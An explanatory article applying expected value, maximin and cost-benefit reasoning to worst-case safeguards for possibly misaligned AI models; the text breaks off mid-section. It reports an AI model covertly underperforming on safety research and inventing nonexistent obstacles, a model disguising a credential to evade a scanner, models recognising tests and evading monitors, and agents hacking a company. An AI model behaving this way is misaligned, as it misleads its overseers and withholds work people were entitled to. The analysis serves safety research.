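# Decision-theoretic justification for worst-case safeguards when AI misalignment is uncertain

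## What must be decided when a model may be misaligned and tests cannot tell?

In AI safety, a worst-case safeguard is a protection designed to work even if the AI model is misaligned and looks for gaps in the protection. Such safeguards take money and time and make the model somewhat less useful, and the developer bears most of this burden whether or not the model needed guarding. Developers and governments therefore have to decide how much to give up for protection against a fault that may not exist. Decision theory, the study of how to choose when the result depends on unknown facts, offers several rules for such choices, and these rules can lead to different decisions. The four approaches relevant here are expected value, maximin, the precautionary principle and robust decision making.

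### Misalignment and the safeguards against it

A model is misaligned when it pursues aims, or acts in ways, that its developers did not intend and would reject. It can be misaligned without malice or even a plan. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the evidence on AI risk, uses a definition that is broader in one respect. It covers systems whose goals conflict with the intentions of "developers, users, or society more broadly", as quoted by ASIS, an association of security professionals. The narrower definition suits a question about safeguards because developers build them.

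Misalignment comes in degrees. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, places today's worst cases in the middle of a spectrum, where a model exploits a loophole or conceals information because doing so advances some objective. A model at the far end would have a lasting objective incompatible with human safety or control. Studies have not shown that any deployed frontier model has such an objective.

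Misalignment is undetected when the tests made before deployment have not revealed it. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), which applies a method from safety engineering to AI, treats undetected misalignment as an error in the overseer's understanding of the system. The overseer believes that testing has verified alignment, but the model deliberately behaves well under evaluation and pursues other aims where detection is unlikely. A fault can also go undetected because no test covered the situation in which it appears, and the developer sees the same clean test report in both cases.

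Many safeguards assume that a system makes occasional errors unrelated to the safeguard itself, so a check that stops nearly all of them leaves little harm. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes such controls for AI assistants, which block forbidden actions and ask the user before sensitive ones. The company then gave some of its staff a model trained to work on a single task for very long stretches. When a scanner stopped this model from using a login credential, the model disguised the credential to get it past the scanner and stated this purpose explicitly in its reasoning. Checking single actions is a weak defence against such behaviour, because each step can look acceptable while the whole sequence leads to something nobody would have approved.

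A worst-case safeguard has to work even when the model is trying to get past it. The usual forms are monitoring of the model's work over a whole task, limits on what it can reach, and staged release, in which a few people use the model first while the developer can still withdraw it. The same safeguard can also catch ordinary errors. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute describes monitoring as a way to catch mistakes, unauthorised actions and unsanctioned strategies. A monitor that catches mistakes counts as a worst-case safeguard only if its designers also built it to withstand deliberate evasion.

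### Why a passed test leaves the question open

Tests cover only some of the situations that arise in real use. Passing them is also evidence of alignment only to the extent that misaligned models fail more often than aligned ones. If aligned models pass 99 times in 100 and misaligned models pass 95 times in 100, a pass multiplies the odds of misalignment by 95/99, which barely changes them. If misaligned models can recognise a test and behave better when they do, their pass rate moves even closer to that of aligned models.

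*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that models can often detect testing, which makes the results less trustworthy. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra's written reasoning mentioned being under evaluation in 41% of samples collected by the evaluator Apollo Research at one high setting of reasoning effort, and in 51% at the maximum. Apollo found little misbehaviour, but said the low rates were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment, because the model showed so much awareness of being tested and Apollo had only three days to test it. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI saw still more signs of awareness in the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

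A more direct way to check the tests is to run them on a model already known to be misaligned. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that standard alignment evaluations failed to distinguish production models from models deliberately trained to be misaligned, including one called "Hacker-Opus". This result does not show how often misalignment arises unintentionally, but it does mean that passing those evaluations cannot rule misalignment out.

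Astra itself is a less artificial case. Its system card described it as better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The evidence was that, on about 54,000 simulated internal coding tasks, Astra was flagged for serious misbehaviour 34 times and Sol 73 times. The AI Security Institute found that Astra attacked outside targets in simulated security exercises, but found no sabotage when it tested for sabotage of AI safety research.

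In November, OpenAI published the report "Covert underperformance on safety research tasks", which Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* quotes at length. On safety work, Astra had been abandoning solutions that worked and reporting obstacles that did not exist. In most of these sessions, OpenAI's monitors did not flag the behaviour as misalignment. Staff discovered it while trying to get their work done. *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, from the Chinese news site IT之家, dates the discovery to August 20, two weeks before the release.

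OpenAI then built pairs of coding tasks that used the same code and differed only in names, comments and documentation. One version looked like safety research and the other like research on making models more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden marking scheme in the safety version and about 16% in the capabilities version, while Sol showed essentially no gap. IT之家 reports that Astra's gap was still 4.7 percentage points after OpenAI excluded open refusals and runs where Astra's reasoning included an explicit decision to withhold help. The gap fell to 0.75 points only after OpenAI also excluded every run with even a passing ethical doubt.

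OpenAI found no sign that Astra was doing this strategically. It thinks excessive caution is the most likely cause, though it cannot rule out motives that never appeared in the written reasoning. The behaviour still counts as misalignment, because OpenAI wanted Astra to do the work or openly refuse, and Astra often did neither. The institute's sabotage test did not exactly fail, since it was designed to detect a related behaviour. The episode does show that a heavily tested model can have a fault that goes undetected until daily use reveals it.

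Deliberate concealment would be even harder to detect. The AI publication Transformer quotes OpenAI as saying that if Astra tried to underperform covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it". Monitoring models in use helps, but Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) find in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

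### Three options and their payoffs

Suppose a developer has a model that has passed its tests. The model is either aligned or misaligned in a way the tests missed. The developer can use the model without worst-case safeguards (deploy bare), use it with them (deploy guarded) or not use it (hold back).

| Option | Model aligned | Model misaligned and undetected |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy bare | 100 | −10,000 |
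| Deploy guarded | 95 | −2,000 |
| Hold back | 0 | 0 |

The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. The 100 units stand for everything a well-behaved model is worth to its users. Safeguards reduce that value by 5 units through computing costs, delay and false alarms that interrupt good work. In one real case, OpenAI estimated in August 2026 that its monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored. That percentage does not convert into units of value, because computing is only one of the losses and a model may be worth far more to its users than it costs to run.

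The figure of −10,000 stands for severe harm from a misaligned model used without safeguards, a hundred times as large as the benefit of an aligned one. Safeguards cut the loss only to −2,000 because they can fail. When OpenAI replayed earlier incidents with its long-running model against a rebuilt monitoring system, the new system caught considerably more than the old one but still missed some actions, all of low severity. Astra could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when researchers told it to try. Holding back yields 0 in both columns because a model that nobody uses does neither good nor harm.

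Deploying the model without safeguards is the best option by 5 units if it is aligned, while withholding it is best by 2,000 units if it is misaligned. Deploying with safeguards is not the best option in either case, so a developer who knew whether the model was aligned would never choose it. The case for safeguards therefore rests entirely on the developer's uncertainty, and its strength depends on what kind of uncertainty that is.

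### Risk, bounded uncertainty and Knightian uncertainty

The table includes no probabilities. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, Cass Sunstein (2024) sorts decisions by how much the decision maker knows about the probabilities of the outcomes. Under risk, each outcome has a known probability, as when an activity kills one person in 100,000. Under bounded uncertainty, the probability is known only to lie within a range, such as between 1% and 5%. Under Knightian uncertainty, people can list the outcomes but cannot assign them any probabilities.

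There are no sharp lines between these categories. A probability range of 1.99% to 2% is practically a known risk, while a range of 1% to 99% is close to knowing nothing. There is also ignorance, where people cannot even list the possible outcomes. The table excludes ignorance by assuming the model has only two possible conditions, but real developers cannot be sure of that.

In 1921, the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, which he called "a quantity susceptible of measurement", from uncertainty in the proper sense, which he said could not be measured. John Maynard Keynes published *A Treatise on Probability* the same year. According to the account that Sunstein quotes, Knight tied uncertainty to the probability itself, while Keynes tied it to the weight of an argument, meaning the amount of evidence behind the probability. If two developers both put the probability of misalignment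 at 1%, one after years of experience with a stable system and the other after a week with a new one, the first estimate has more weight.

In 1937, Keynes wrote that there was no scientific basis for calculating probabilities about the prospect of a European war or the price of copper twenty years ahead: "We simply do not know" (Phillips-Robins 2022, *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*). People still have to act, and he thought they do so by relying on conventions that are liable to collapse, such as assuming that the future will resemble the present. Sunstein's modern example is the argument that artificial intelligence will not produce horrific harm because new technologies have not done so until now.

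Many economists deny that Knightian uncertainty exists. Milton Friedman, following the statistician L. J. Savage, wrote in 1976 that we may treat people as if they assigned a numerical probability to every conceivable event. We can infer these probabilities from people's choices. For example, a developer who deploys a model without safeguards instead of with them gains 5 units if the model is aligned and loses an extra 8,000 if it is not. Someone who weighs outcomes by their probabilities and still makes that choice must think misalignment is very unlikely, even if they say they have no idea how likely it is.

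Phillips-Robins sets out the Dutch book argument, which goes further and is meant to show that refusing to think in probabilities is irrational. A person willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the model is misaligned, and another 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it is aligned, would spend $1.20 to get back exactly one dollar. Someone whose prices obey the laws of probability cannot be led into a guaranteed loss like this. But the argument depends on the premise that a rational person will always take one side or the other of any bet, which many critics find far-fetched because people can decline to bet. Phillips-Robins replies that people who can decline bets still cannot avoid making decisions. For the developer, holding back is also a decision, and it gives up 95 units if the guarded model would have been fine.

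Sunstein accepts that probabilities of a sort can be inferred from choices, but denies that this refutes Knight's idea of uncertainty. His two Labradors also make choices, about cars, strangers and mysterious noises, and an observer could calculate probabilities from those, but it hardly follows that the dogs never face real uncertainty. The same point applies to an urn that holds 250 blue and green balls in an undisclosed proportion, where a person who draws a blue ball wins $1,000 and one who draws a green ball loses $1,000. Someone may be willing to draw, but that willingness is no evidence of what is in the urn.

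Sunstein seems right on this point. Friedman and Savage show that a person who chooses consistently can be described as if they held probabilities, whereas Knight was asking whether anything in the world supports those numbers. A developer could choose consistently while putting the probability of misalignment at one in ten, or at one in ten million. The principle of insufficient reason, which treats every possibility as equally likely, does not help either. Sunstein calls it arbitrary, and the payoff table shows why. With one column for an aligned model and one for a misaligned model, the principle gives misalignment a probability of one half. If we split the misaligned column into "careless" and "scheming", the probability rises to two thirds, although nobody has learned anything about the model.

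Still, Sunstein thinks the pure case is "pretty rare", because regulators can usually name at least a range of probabilities. For a new AI model, that range may be wide. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that expert opinion on the likelihood of losing control of AI systems "varies greatly". Tests that a misaligned model would also pass do little to narrow the range. Even without probabilities, Sunstein argues, people can roughly weigh costs and benefits as long as they can say how much worse one outcome is than another, and the table at least provides that information.

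The four approaches give a developer in this position different ways to choose. To use expected value, the developer estimates the probability of misalignment, multiplies each payoff by the probability of its column, and favours the option with the highest total. Maximin requires only the worst outcome of each option, and the developer picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Under the precautionary principle, which is a family of rules, the developer protects against serious harm before science has established that the harm will occur. In robust decision making, the developer considers a wide set of possible futures and looks for an option that does acceptably in many of them, even if it is the best choice in none.

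## When does expected value alone justify a safeguard?

To use expected value, the developer needs a number that the payoff table leaves out: the probability p that the model is misaligned. The probability that the model is aligned is then 1 − p, and the three options are worth:

- Deploy bare: 100(1 − p) − 10,000p = 100 − 10,100p
- Deploy guarded: 95(1 − p) − 2,000p = 95 − 2,095p
- Hold back: 0

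### The break-even probabilities

Deploying bare is worth the most when p is zero, but its value falls almost five times as fast as that of deploying guarded when p rises. At the break-even probability the two are equal:

100 − 10,100p = 95 − 2,095p

8,005p = 5

p = 5/8,005 ≈ 0.06%

Deploying without the safeguard is worth the same as deploying with it when p ≈ 0.06%, or about one chance in 1,600. Deploying with the safeguard is worth the same as holding back when 95 = 2,095p, which gives p ≈ 4.5%, or about one chance in 22. So the developer should deploy without the safeguard if p is below 0.06%, deploy with it if p is between 0.06% and 4.5%, and hold back if p is above 4.5%.

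| Probability of misalignment | Deploy bare | Deploy guarded | Hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99.0 | 94.8 | 0 |
| 0.1% | 89.9 | 92.9 | 0 |
| 1% | −1.0 | 74.1 | 0 |
| 10% | −910.0 | −114.5 | 0 |

In general, a safeguard is worth using when the probability of misalignment, p, times the loss it averts exceeds the expected loss from using it. Here the safeguards avert a loss of 8,000 if the model is misaligned and cause a loss of 5 if it is aligned, so they are worth using when 8,000p > 5(1 − p). When p is small, 1 − p is close to 1, so the threshold is approximately 5/8,000, or 0.06%.

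Safeguards also make some models usable that would otherwise be too dangerous. Without safeguards, the developer would have to withhold any model whose probability of misalignment is above 0.99%, where the expected value of deploying it, 100 − 10,100p, reaches zero. Safeguards raise that threshold to 4.5%.

The calculation includes all the harm, whoever suffers it. A developer who expects to bear only a tenth of the harm would put −1,000 and −200 in the misaligned column. It would then add safeguards only if the probability of misalignment were above 0.6%, and hold back only if it were above 32%. A government and a company can therefore disagree about what to do even when they agree on the probability.

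### Disagreement about the probability

Suppose one adviser puts the probability of misalignment at 0.1% and another at 10%, and the developer cannot tell who is right. Both figures are above 0.06%, so both advisers would reject deploying the model without safeguards. They disagree only about whether it is safe enough to use with them.

The developer can settle this by deciding how much to trust each of them. If the second adviser gets weight w and the first gets 1 − w, deploying guarded is worth:

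95 − 2,095 × [(1 − w) × 0.1% + w × 10%]

The bracket is the weighted mean of the two estimates, so the disagreement affects the formula only through that mean. With equal weights the mean is 5.05%, and holding back is slightly better because deploying guarded is worth about −11. If the developer gives the second adviser a weight of 20%, the mean falls to about 2.1% and deploying guarded is worth 51. Holding back becomes the better choice when that weight exceeds about 45%.

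High estimates strongly raise the mean probability of misalignment. If a developer is 99% sure that the model cannot be misaligned, and puts the remaining 1% on a 10% chance that it is, the mean is 0.1%, which is still enough to justify safeguards.

All this holds for a single choice. If the developer can learn something and then choose again, the spread of the estimates also matters, because wider disagreement leaves more to learn.

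### How well the safeguards must work

In the example, safeguards avert 80% of the loss from a misaligned model. That share is as uncertain as the probability of misalignment, and changing it moves both break-even points. If safeguards avert a share e of the 10,000-unit loss, the lower break-even point is 5/(5 + 10,000e) and the upper one is 95/(95 + 10,000(1 − e)).

| Share of the loss averted | Safeguards pay above | Holding back is best above |
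|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.50% | 1.0% |
| 50% | 0.10% | 1.9% |
| 80% | 0.06% | 4.5% |
| 95% | 0.05% | 16% |
| 99% | 0.05% | 49% |

For any reasonably good safeguard, the lower point barely moves as the share of loss averted changes, but the upper point moves a great deal because it depends on the harm that gets through. A developer who puts the probability of misalignment at 3% and believes the safeguards avert 80% of the loss will deploy with them and expect to gain 32 units. If they actually avert only 50%, the same decision has an expected value of −58 units.

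A safeguard that gives up 5% of the model's value is not worth having at any probability of misalignment if it averts less than 5% of the loss, because either deploying without it or not deploying is always better. Developers can easily overestimate how much of the loss a monitor averts if they judge it only by how well it catches ordinary mistakes.

### What the published estimates measure

Researchers and forecasters have published many probabilities for AI catastrophe, but these are different from p, the probability that one given model is misaligned.

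In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI causes human extinction within the next decade above 10%, as the L.A. Times reported in *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). He was giving a personal view and later added that the risk from today's models remains low, according to Financial Express' *'AI could kill all humans'*. The two statements are consistent because the 10% covers every system that anyone might build in those ten years, including systems far more capable than today's.

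Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the methods behind current AI, told the BBC that 10% within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate". International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* also quotes Hinton as saying nobody knows how to estimate it. In The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction from AI at 10% or more. These figures, too, are about AI as a whole.

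Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who sits on OpenAI's board, gave a warning with a much shorter horizon but no number. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, quotes him as seeing "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". By November Christiano saw a reasonable chance of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people or overthrows the government. Mother Jones, in *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), calls the idea of an overthrow that soon an outlier even among people who fear AI takeover. The six-month horizon makes the warning more relevant to existing models, but the warning still covers all of them at once.

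Surveys give lower figures, and the wording of the question matters a lot. Between May 19 and June 10, 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel about an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's people within five years. As Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports, the median answers depended on how fast AI progresses by 2030:

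| AI progress | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The institute also asked about an AI-driven event that causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and the median expert estimate was 62%. A misaligned model could do severe damage without coming near the first threshold, and people misusing a perfectly obedient model could cross either one.

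In 2023, the research group AI Impacts asked thousands of authors in the AI field how likely extinction or something similarly bad was. The median answer was 5% on most versions of the question and 10% on one, according to the group's *FAQ*. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects to how the group framed the question.

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 4,000 researchers for *What are AI researchers worried about?* and asked them an open question about what worried them most. Existential threat was not the main answer (Responsible AI UK, *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*). The two surveys are compatible, since someone can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about something more likely. But an open question about worries doesn't give a probability, either for one model or for many.

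Estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe vary widely. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) cites a study in which a sceptical group put the probability of an existential catastrophe at 0.1% and a concerned group put it at 25%. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) lists individual estimates from 0% (Yann LeCun) to almost 100% (Eliezer Yudkowsky). Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of a catastrophe before 2050. Three mathematicians put it at 60–80%, others called it low, and others still thought too little was known to give an estimate.

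Converting any of these figures into p requires further assumptions. Suppose the chance of catastrophe over a decade is 10%, all of it comes from misalignment, and the risk is divided equally among 200 frontier models. Each model's risk is then about 0.05%, just under the level at which safeguards are worthwhile in the example. But extinction would be far worse than −10,000, so the developer would also have to change the payoffs, which would lower the break-even probability.

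The opposite error is also possible. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was misaligned when it quietly did worse work on safety research, and no catastrophe followed. The chance that a given model is misaligned in some respect may therefore be much higher than any estimate of the chance of catastrophe. The −10,000 in the payoff table must be the average harm from the kinds of misalignment that p includes, so if p includes mild faults, the average must include their mild consequences.

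### Jones on how much a society should spend

The same reasoning applies to a whole economy, except that a society can choose how much to spend, not just whether to adopt a safeguard. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) calculates the best amount.

The calculation needs a money value for lives, which economists infer from what people pay to reduce small risks, as Platypus Economics explains. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to cut their risk of death by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. US agencies use roughly that figure. Airbags cost about $1.2 million for each life they save, so by this standard they are well worth the money.

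In Jones's model, society has income y, spends x on reducing the risk from AI and consumes the rest, c. The probability of extinction, δ(x), falls as spending rises. If people survive, their future is worth V, which Jones discounts by a factor β. Society chooses x to maximise u(c) + (1 − δ(x))βV, where u(c) is the benefit of consuming now. At the best level of spending, this first-order condition holds:

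u′(c) = −δ′(x)βV

The left side is what one more dollar of consumption would add to well-being today. The right side is what the same dollar would add if spent on safety, by making survival more likely. As long as the right side is larger, society should move money from consumption to safety.

Multiplying both sides by x and dividing them by u′(c)c gives a more useful form, in which s is the share of income that goes to safety:

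s/(1 − s) = η × δ × βV/(u′(c)c)

Here η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, δ is the risk itself, and the last factor is the value of the remaining years of life relative to a year's consumption. Jones first uses deliberately cautious numbers, setting η at 0.01 and the risk at 1% over the next two decades. A life worth $10 million is about 180 times annual consumption of $56,000 per person. The product, 0.01 × 1% × 180, is 1.8%, so society should spend at least about 1.8% of GDP to reduce the risk.

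The full model gives a much higher figure. Its baseline assumes a 1% extinction risk that arrives after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. With these numbers, optimal spending is 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The baseline gives no weight to future generations. If Jones counts one future generation the size of the present population, the optimum rises to 29.5%.

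Most of the increase from 1.8% to 15.8% comes from a more optimistic assumption about how effective the spending is. The baseline solution sets η at 0.275 instead of 0.01. Researchers know little about the value of η, and the result depends heavily on it.

Jones tests this by running the model 10 million times with random inputs. The initial risk varies evenly between 0% and 2%, the removable share between 0% and 100%, and the effectiveness of spending just as widely. Optimal spending averages 8.1% of GDP and is at least 1% of GDP in 65.1% of the runs. When Jones raises the upper limit on the initial risk to 10%, the average rises to 20.7%.

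In 33.1% of the original runs, however, the best amount is zero. This happens when even the first dollar spent on safety buys less than a dollar's worth of expected benefit. Jones approximates the condition as:

effectiveness × years of spending × willingness to pay < 1

Willingness to pay is the expected value of the lives that could be saved, measured in years of GDP. In the baseline, willingness to pay is 0.6, effectiveness is 0.5 and spending lasts ten years. The product of the three is 3, so spending is well worth it. If safety spending were a fifth as effective, the product would be 0.6 and society should spend nothing. If the initial risk were 0.1% instead of 1%, the product would be 0.3 and society should again spend nothing. As with the developer's break-even rule, either a small risk or an ineffective safeguard can be enough to make protection a waste.

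Jones also compares AI with Covid-19, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of around 0.3%. The comparison shows that societies accept costs of this size, but Jones concedes there is little sense that 4% was the right amount. Jones also assumes that someone will develop advanced AI, so the paper leaves out the option of not building it. Growiec and Prettner include that option. In their model, a planner who cannot eliminate the risk of doom would often prefer not to build transformative AI, unless well-being can keep rising with wealth without limit.

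Jones is now on leave from Stanford and works at Anthropic, but the paper came before that move, according to Platypus Economics. A developer should be careful about applying the paper to a single model, because it supports large spending on AI safety across society when that spending works but doesn't establish whether a particular monitor works.

### A government cost-benefit test

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, reach a similar conclusion using the methods US agencies already use to judge road safety and pollution rules. They consider a set of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters, which together would cost less than $400 billion over ten years. They think these measures would take at least 0.1 percentage points off the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people.

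Such a catastrophe would kill at least five in nine people, so the measures lower each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points. Across 330 million people, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation. At $7 million per life, the lowest figure in the Department of Transportation's range, this is worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley assume that the benefit arrives only at the end of the decade and discount it by 7% a year, which leaves $646 billion. Americans alive today would receive about $517 billion of that, which is still more than the cost.

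They deliberately leave out future generations, because an argument based on everyone who might ever live would also justify extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk, and they think voters would never accept those sacrifices. Their argument relies only on living people's interest in not being killed.

The figure of 0.1 points is a judgement, which they defend by asking whether the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of every thousand worlds like ours. It has some room for error. At $646 billion per 0.1 points, the measures would pay for themselves if they cut the risk by just 0.062 points. (This is close to the developer's 0.06% only by coincidence.)

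Most of the money would go to pandemic defence, though, so the result does not test AI safeguards. The AI safety and governance part might cost up to $10 billion. On the same valuation, it would have to lower the risk by only about 0.0015 points to justify its cost, but the calculation does not show that it would.

### Are the inputs just guesses?

In November 2026, Breakthrough Journal published an essay titled "p(Doom) Is Stupid", after the nickname for the probability that AI destroys humanity. Its two writers, who have spent much of their careers challenging apocalyptic claims about the environment, distrust the assumptions and mathematics behind "seemingly precise" claims about catastrophe. They want analysts to examine how a disaster could actually happen, and they expect the risks to look much like older ones.

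Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, raises a related objection in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*. She says people must be able to prove or disprove a scientific claim. A 10% chance of extinction within a decade fails that test, since nine more uneventful years would fit the estimate well.

The usual reply is Friedman's point that every choice implies a probability. By the break-even points, a developer who deploys without safeguards acts as if the chance of misalignment were below 0.06%, and one who does not deploy acts as if it were above 4.5%. A person who finds all such numbers absurd but deploys without safeguards is in effect betting at odds of 1,600 to 1 that the model is aligned.

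Sunstein's objection to Friedman still holds, because such a number isn't evidence about the model. The argument can also be too easy to make when the threshold is this low. The blog Reflective Altruism criticises what it calls the "nontrivial probability gambit", which is answering a lack of evidence for a claim by saying that the claim still deserves some nontrivial probability. Anyone can say that the chance of misalignment is surely above one in 1,600. The same reasoning would work for many other dangers, including ones that nobody should spend money on.

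The case for AI safeguards is more than a gambit because there is evidence of the kind that the Breakthrough essay asks for. OpenAI's long-running model disguised a credential to get it past a scanner, and standard evaluations failed to identify models that researchers had deliberately made misaligned. The essay is right that several alarming incidents happened in training or testing, and that OpenAI had switched off its standard safeguards in the best-known one, in which AI agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. But its statement that there is no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment applies to commercial models "subject to reasonable safeguards", so it offers little support for deploying models without them.

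The writers also call the concept of misalignment incoherent, because people apply the word both to a model that follows instructions to make a bioweapon and to one that breaks instructions by hacking a website. Defining misalignment as behavior the developer did not intend resolves this, since the developer would reject both.

A good safety record could not yet show that p is below 0.06%. Showing that with 95% confidence would take about 4,800 comparable models with no case of serious misalignment. People trust many new machines without thousands of precedents because engineers understand how those machines work, but nobody understands a frontier model that well.

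The size of the harm is also a guess, and the critics' objection is stronger here. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue that analysts cannot even list the possible AI catastrophes, let alone assign them probabilities. As a remedy, Carpenter (2026) suggests in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster to Estimate Its Costs* that the US government, which already makes insurers price hypothetical terrorist attacks, could make them do the same for severe AI risks.

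Until such estimates exist, a developer can calculate how large the averted loss would have to be to justify the safeguards. If p is 1%, safeguards that sacrifice 5 units of value are justified once they avert a loss of more than 495, about five times what an aligned model is worth. If p is 0.1%, they have to avert a loss of about 5,000. Someone who doubts the −10,000 figure can judge whether these smaller losses are believable.

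Lohn would go further and stop summarising the risk in a single probability, because it hides how much evidence the estimate rests on, which Keynes called the weight of an argument. Lohn proposes that experts report separately how strong the evidence is for and against a catastrophe, with ignorance making up the rest. A developer who decides once by expected value would treat any two experts who give catastrophe a 25% chance alike, even if one had much more evidence than the other.

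Rough estimates are therefore enough to justify adding cheap and reasonably effective safeguards, provided that the possible harm is large, because doing so makes sense across most of the range of p that people seriously defend. The developer's choice between deploying with safeguards and not deploying is much less secure. It depends on whether p is nearer 1% or 10% and on how much harm gets past the safeguards, and current evidence isn't enough to settle either question.

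## Why assume the worst about a model that is probably not hostile?

The amount of harm that gets past safeguards depends on how a misaligned model responds to them. Designers of worst-case safeguards assume that it will look for gaps. This assumption can seem odd for a product that its developer trained to be helpful and that probably is.

### The case that models are not adversaries

Pope (2023), in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, makes this objection at length. Yudkowsky wants AI researchers to think like computer security experts, who expect an attacker to find any flaw they leave. Pope replies that training has no attacker. When a security product blocks 99% of new attacks, attackers adapt until it blocks almost none. But in his view, a training technique that gives a model good values 99% of the time will keep doing so, because gradient descent (the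 procedure that adjusts a model step by step to reduce its errors) does not change to defeat the technique.

Pope points out that the adversaries who appear after a model's release are its users. People could use clever prompts to make ChatGPT break its rules, but ChatGPT did not steer ordinary conversations towards such prompts. Pope concedes that a bad enough training failure would make the model itself an adversary. He would rather avoid creating such a model than build defences against it, since a defence that holds against every hostile intelligence is probably impossible.

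This seems right as a claim about training, but the developer in the running example has finished training and must decide what to do with the model. A technique that works 99% of the time leaves a 1% chance that this model is misaligned. That is well above the break-even probability of 0.06%, so safeguards are worthwhile even in Pope's hopeful case.

The developer needs to know both how likely the model is to be misaligned and how it would behave if it were. Pope's argument is about the likelihood. It gives no reason to think that a misaligned model would avoid exploiting gaps in its safeguards.

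Arbital's *AI safety mindset* gives a different answer, which doesn't depend on the model being hostile. A system that searches hard for ways to reach its goal may find some that its designers never thought of. Designing safeguards for such a system is therefore much like designing a code that a clever opponent will try to break.

### Shlegeris on the reasons for assuming the worst

In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, Shlegeris (2021) lists six reasons why people assume the worst about AI and thinks researchers often confuse them. The most important distinction is between facing something that optimises against you and picking from a set that includes some bad members.

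Suppose a misaligned AI proposes actions and ten clever people check them for hidden dangers. The AI will choose proposals whose dangers the checkers miss. The checkers are not safe even if only a tiny fraction of all possible actions would be disastrous, because the AI is not choosing at random. Shlegeris thinks people in this position should look for systems they can strongly argue are infallible.

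Training is more like a draw from a set. Gradient descent arrives at one of a vast number of possible models, some of which may be misaligned, but it isn't a search for misaligned ones. The risk therefore depends on how common they are, and a technique that makes them half as common halves it. But closing half of the harmful routes open to a model that is already misaligned may achieve nothing, because the model can use the rest. Shlegeris admits to confusing these two cases until just before writing the post.

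The distinction between hostile and non-hostile models becomes less clear when developers train a model on the same tests they use to judge it. Gradient descent then favours whatever passes, including models whose faults the tests don't detect, so training is in effect a search for gaps in the tests, even though nobody intends it to be.

Shlegeris's other reasons have more to do with research and planning:

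- Cryptographers assume that an eavesdropper reads every message. They don't believe this, but a method that works under that assumption also works in easier conditions.
- Researchers may want to work where they can make the most difference. If the chance of a good outcome follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve as research progresses, an extra bit of progress adds about 25 times as much when the chance is 50% as when it is 1% or 99%. People who think disaster is unlikely therefore have a reason to study situations worse than the one they expect.
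- Many unlikely faults can add up. If 100 independent faults each have a chance of one in a thousand, the chance that at least one occurs is about 9.5%.
- People tend to be too optimistic about their plans.

The cryptographers' reason applies well to safeguards, since a monitor that withstands deliberate evasion should also handle carelessness. It no longer applies if the assumption is so harsh that no design can meet it. The argument about research effort doesn't apply to safeguards, because it can help a scientist choose what to study but can't help determine whether a particular model needs guarding.

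How to answer someone who calls a danger far-fetched depends on which of these reasons applies. If a misaligned model is choosing the action, the answer is that it will pick strange actions because they work. If the worry is about what training produces, the two sides should argue about how common misaligned models are.

### A safeguard that closes 99 routes out of 100

Suppose a model could cause the 10,000 units of harm in the payoff table by any of 100 routes, and a safeguard closes 99 of them. If the model takes a route at random by mistake, it has a 1 in 100 chance of taking the open one, so the safeguard cuts the expected loss from 10,000 to 100. If the model searches for the open route and finds it, the loss is still 10,000.

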